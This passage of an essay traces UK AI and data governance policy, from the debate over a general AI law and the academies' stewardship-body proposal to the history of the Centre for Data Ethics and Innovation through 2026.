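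This answers much of the complaint about recruitment, provided the general regulators have the staff and money to enforce the law. It is less convincing for general-purpose models. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked how the UK managed risks at the design and development stage, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that government could regulate better when it could identify "particular risks and harms". He added that developers must also obey existing law, such as privacy rules. Privacy law limits the data a developer may use, but it was not written to decide whether a highly capable model is safe to release. Vallance's "vast majority" allows for rules on the few systems that point-of-use regulation cannot cover, and such rules would be compatible with most of what the Society recommended.

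### The campaign for an AI law

In May 2024 the Commons committee on science and technology told the next government to be ready to legislate on AI. Eight years earlier, it had called general regulation "too soon". Regulators had assured the committee that they were well placed to deal with AI in their own fields. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee still welcomed the government's decision to look for gaps in regulators' powers, and warned that the coming general election would delay any new law to fill them. The Lords had asked for a similar search in 2018.

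Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the Lords committee, has gone much further. He put his name to the 2018 report's conclusion that a general AI law would be inappropriate "at this stage", but by 2023 he was promoting his own AI regulation bill. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, wrote that a "wait and see, voluntary, partial domain-specific approach" was no longer acceptable. His view is consistent with the 2018 report, which left open the possibility that legislation would be needed later.

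Holmes relied partly on public opinion. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), a critic of the government cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 72% of people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if specific regulation applied to it. However, people who want specific regulation do not necessarily want a single law, and new sector-by-sector rules might satisfy many of them.

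Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied in the November 2025 exchange, said that AI was "already regulated" and that regulators could tailor their rules to each context. She would not say when the government might introduce a bill, according to Hansard. Holmes raised the issue again on 4 June 2026, opening a short debate by asking whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill. He answered "Yes", and by the end of his speech he was asking for the bill "now" (Hansard, *AI Regulation Bill*, 2026).

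On 16 July 2026, the government repeated that it would legislate where needed, as Parliament had with the Online Safety Act, but still believed that "context-specific regulation" was best, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*. The UK therefore entered the second half of 2026 without a general AI law. Ministers now defended this by arguing that regulation should depend on context, as Donnelly's group had in 2017 and several witnesses to the Lords had later that year. They no longer relied mainly on the argument, made by MPs in 2016, that the technology was too young.

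## The companion report and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

A country that leaves AI to its sector regulators still needs someone to notice problems that none of them covers. The Royal Society wanted a new body to do this for data. The proposal came from the Society's joint study with the British Academy rather than from Donnelly's group, which had left the design of data governance to that study. The joint study had begun before the group's report and would almost certainly have gone ahead without it. Any link between the machine learning report and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government announced in November 2017, is therefore indirect.

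### The stewardship body

The plant scientist Ottoline Leyser and the lawyer Genevra Richardson chaired the joint study. *Data management and use* (2017) called for a set of high-level principles for all data governance and a body to "steward the evolution of the governance landscape as a whole".

The overarching principle was that data governance should promote human flourishing. Writing as the British Academy's head of policy, Davis (2018), in *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world*, explained that the phrase was deliberately broad and included wellbeing and the need for communities to thrive. Under it came four supporting principles, which the British Academy and Royal Society later restated in a joint reply to the government. Systems of data governance should:

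- safeguard the rights and interests of individuals and of groups
- settle trade-offs in the open, accountably and with a wide range of people involved
- look for methods that work, and learn from failures as well as successes
- strengthen the democratic arrangements already in place.

The principle of human flourishing would settle few disputes on its own. If a hospital is deciding whether to give patient records to a company developing a diagnostic tool, better diagnosis and medical privacy both help people flourish. The supporting principles do not settle the dispute either, but under the second, the hospital should make the choice openly and involve the people it affects.

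The academies also sorted the functions of governance into three groups. The first was to anticipate, monitor and evaluate. The second was to build good practices and set standards. The third was to clarify, enforce and remedy, which ranged from gathering evidence to imposing penalties. Many organisations already did parts of this work, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK Statistics Authority, universities and the courts. The stewardship body would make sure somebody was doing each part. Where nobody was, it would mainly recommend how others could fill the gap, and would do the work itself only if no other organisation could.

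The academies wanted this body to be independent of government, industry, academia and civil society, but also "tightly coupled to decision processes". These requirements are hard to combine because ministers usually control the advisers closest to their decisions.

Leyser (2017) argued for the body in a letter to Lord Patel, who chaired the Lords Science and Technology Committee. She wrote that data protection law covered only personal data, whereas many benefits would come from linking personal data with other kinds. Regulators such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority each dealt with some aspects of data governance. Individual grievances about a new technology seemed to have to reach a critical point before anyone clarified the rules, and meanwhile organisations might avoid uses of data that the public would have welcomed. She also argued that governance should focus on the uses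 of data-driven technologies rather than the technologies themselves, a position Donnelly's group shared.

### A commission already promised

The Conservatives had promised a similar body before the academies reported. *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2017*, written for the June election, included an expert "Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament on how data was used and how to prevent its abuse. The party published the manifesto in May, about three weeks after the machine learning report and six weeks before the data governance report.

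The Conservatives could have read the machine learning report before writing their manifesto, but there is no sign that they took the idea for the commission from it, and Donnelly's group had not proposed one. They cited Britain's record in regulating embryology as a precedent for governing data, much as Nick Jennings had praised the Warnock Commission to MPs a year earlier. But embryology is such a familiar example in British debates about new technology that the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

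Research Professional News reported that the digital minister, Matt Hancock, backed an advisory body on BBC radio on the day the data governance report came out. His party had already promised such a body, but its design was still open. On 10 July, according to Hansard (2017), the minister Lord Ashton told peers that the government had not yet been specific about the commission's "structure, function and remit". He said he could be more precise about timing once ministers had considered various reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report". This is better evidence of influence than anything the academies later wrote about themselves, because Lord Ashton was speaking before the decision and had no need to flatter them.

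Hall and Pesenti added their support that October, reprinting the proposal in their review and suggesting that the body should cover AI as well as data. They also warned that giving its functions to the AI Council or the Alan Turing Institute would create conflicts of interest. The council's role was to help the industry grow, and the Turing does AI research itself. The warning counted against the design that MPs had favoured in 2016, a standing commission on AI based at the Turing.

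The Centre's wide scope probably did not come from Hall and Pesenti. When Baroness Grender asked in July whether the promised commission would deal with machine learning and algorithms, Ashton replied that data ethics covered many things beyond privacy, "such as artificial intelligence".

The Chancellor announced the Centre in the Budget of 22 November 2017, and the Industrial Strategy white paper set out plans for it five days later. Theresa May gave more details at Davos in January, when the Centre had a budget of £9 million. Leyser wrote that the Centre "reflects our recommendations". Davis called it "in part a direct response" to them, and "in part" is fair given the manifesto.

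### Which reports the government credited

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (June 2018) traces the idea for the Centre to the manifesto commitment and "a number of wider calls" for a new body. A footnote lists three such calls: the data governance report, a 2016 report on big data by the Commons Science and Technology Committee, and a 2016 paper by the Royal Statistical Society. It does not list the machine learning report.

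Officials did cite the machine learning report, along with a PwC study, for a list of ways in which AI could improve people's lives, such as faster drug discovery and less traffic congestion, though they got the report's title slightly wrong. The report also appears in an annex of 14 publications that they described as an "important foundation" for the Centre's design. The annex includes the data governance report, the Hall–Pesenti review, the Lords report and a proposal by Nesta for a machine intelligence commission, so it is hard to judge from the list how much any one of them contributed.

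The annex also includes the 2016 Commons report on robotics and AI, in which MPs proposed a standing commission with much the same tasks as the Centre. But officials cited the same committee's earlier report on big data for the idea of a new body. Their account therefore traces the Centre to a debate about data ethics that began before either Royal Society report.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its consultation response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), in November. The response cited neither report, though it listed the two academies among more than 100 respondents.

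The government would probably have created some advisory body on data ethics even without the academies' report, given the manifesto and the calls from 2016. The data governance report is more likely to have affected what the body did.

### How closely the Centre followed the proposal

The Centre most closely matches the data governance report in its functions. The government asked it to "analyse and anticipate", to "agree and articulate best practice" and to "advise on the need for action". The academies replied that these mirrored their own three groups of functions. The first two pairs are close, and the third differs little in practice. The academies had included enforcement and the Centre could only advise, but they had meant the stewardship body to leave most enforcement to others and see that they did it. Officials had cited the report's pages on the new body, so it is plausible that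 they borrowed the scheme. The evidence is not conclusive, because most advisory bodies look ahead, promote good practice and give advice.

The government adopted less of what the academies had recommended on principles. The draft terms of reference in June allowed the Centre to set "high-level ethical principles" for the use of data and AI. By November the government had removed that line, and neither of its documents mentioned human flourishing. This was a substantial omission because the academies had put principles first among their recommendations.

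They had more success with public engagement, which they and several other respondents had asked the government to make more prominent. The final terms gave the Centre a separate task of engaging citizens and consumers to understand their attitudes. The government refused to add large education campaigns, saying other organisations were better placed to run them.

The Centre was to advise on the governance of AI as well as data, which departed from the way Donnelly's group had divided the subject. Because the group defined governance so broadly, a national body advising on AI in general comes close to what the group had advised against. In practice the conflict was limited. Officials wrote that the applications of these technologies often needed governing, rather than the technologies themselves, and they expected any new powers to go to existing regulators. The Centre was also supposed to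 test how far the right rules varied between sectors, which allowed for the group's argument from context without assuming it was correct.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence worried in April 2018 that the Centre might drift into being a regulator. Two months later the government ruled this out. The academies agreed, partly because organisations might be less willing to talk to a body that could punish them. But the academies also suggested that regulators might one day have a duty to consult the Centre and take account of its advice.

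The Centre was much less independent than proposed. It began as an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the Secretary of State, and the two had to agree each year's work programme. Hall and Pesenti had warned against giving the stewardship functions to bodies with an interest in AI's growth. The department had such an interest because it jointly ran the Office for AI, whose mission was to increase the use of AI.

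Some businesses responding to the consultation thought the proposals focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Other respondents, particularly charities and academics, doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. The academies acknowledged that ethics and innovation were sometimes in tension, but they also thought the list of proposed topics dwelt on problems at the expense of opportunities.

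The government promised some safeguards. It would respond to substantive recommendations within six months, the Centre's reports would be public, and the Secretary of State would lay the Centre's annual report before Parliament. But the Centre was advising the same government that made these promises, and a later minister could abandon them without changing the law.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

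The academies were already helping to set up a second body, outside government. In July 2017 Ashton told peers that the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, was planning an independent convention on data ethics with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society and the Turing. The plan led to the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which both academies were partners.

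Leyser thought the two bodies would complement each other. The convention could consider fundamental, long-term questions, while the Centre dealt with more immediate problems and advised on legislation. The academies divided the work in much the same way when they replied to the consultation.

The academies had wanted one organisation that was independent and had a formal role in government decisions, but the Ada Lovelace Institute had no such role and the Centre was not independent. The institute is a more direct product of the academies' work than the Centre is, since they helped to found it, but it could not make ministers or regulators respond to its findings. It later campaigned for central oversight of AI rules, which suggests it believed neither body had filled the gap.

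### Reviews, and a statutory footing that never came

Ministers chose the Centre's first large projects in the Autumn 2018 Budget, commissioning one review of how organisations use data to shape what people see online and another of bias in decisions made with algorithms. The Centre published both in 2020. The topic of bias overlapped with the fairness research that Donnelly's group had wanted funders to support, but respondents to the consultation had also raised it, giving automated recruitment as an example.

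Davis's main worry in January 2018 was that the Centre would become a talking shop, producing "one-off reports looking at single abstract issues". The two reviews dealt with concrete problems, so his criticism only partly fits them. But reviewing selected topics for ministers is a narrower job than overseeing how all the parts of data governance work together.

The Centre needed a secure legal position for the wider job. In June 2018 the government called a statutory footing "critical" to the Centre's independence and promised to seek one as soon as possible. By November it wanted to wait until after an initial phase, and made the plan subject to approvals and parliamentary time. The case for waiting was reasonable, and many respondents accepted it. A trial period would show which powers the Centre needed before Parliament fixed them in law.

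ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported in February 2020 that Lord Evans, chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, endorsed what was still the government's intention to make the Centre an independent statutory body. His committee, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, thought that regulators would need independent guidance because AI was developing so quickly, and recommended that the Centre provide it. The committee's later *AI follow up report* described that role as the government's "then published intention".

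When Taylor stepped down, he defended the combination of aims that had troubled some respondents. He wrote in his foreword to the centre's two-year review that there was "no inherent contradiction" between ethics and innovation (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). Even if he was right, the academies' case for independence would stand, because staff who believe in both aims can still find it awkward to criticise the department that employs them.

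### Renaming, dispersal and the position in 2026

In February 2024, on the day it confirmed its policy of relying on existing regulators, the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described it as a directorate that developed tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI. The government said the new name better reflected the unit's mission. By then the Centre had become the opposite of what the Lords had feared. It was an ordinary part of a department, and its job was to help organisations use AI.

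The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. On 22 January 2025, its staff announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* that their work would pass to the expanded Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit, both in the same department.

That October the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the renaming had not changed the Centre's remit, although its functions had evolved since 2018 (Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). In a second answer the same day, Murray (2025) listed work the department had kept, including algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data while revealing less of it. Some of the Centre's expertise therefore survived, but no single body now had the task of advising the government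 on gaps in how the country governs data and AI. That task was the part of the Centre's work closest to the academies' proposal.

In May 2026 the department redirected surviving work on ethics guidance so that it could replace outdated computer systems faster, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

Two months later the government abolished the department itself. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office, and other responsibilities went to an enlarged business department and a revived Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Government Digital Service moved to the latter, along with whatever it had inherited from the Centre. The Institute for Government criticised the break-up,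 arguing that the old department could at least consider AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies and the government's wider digital strategy.
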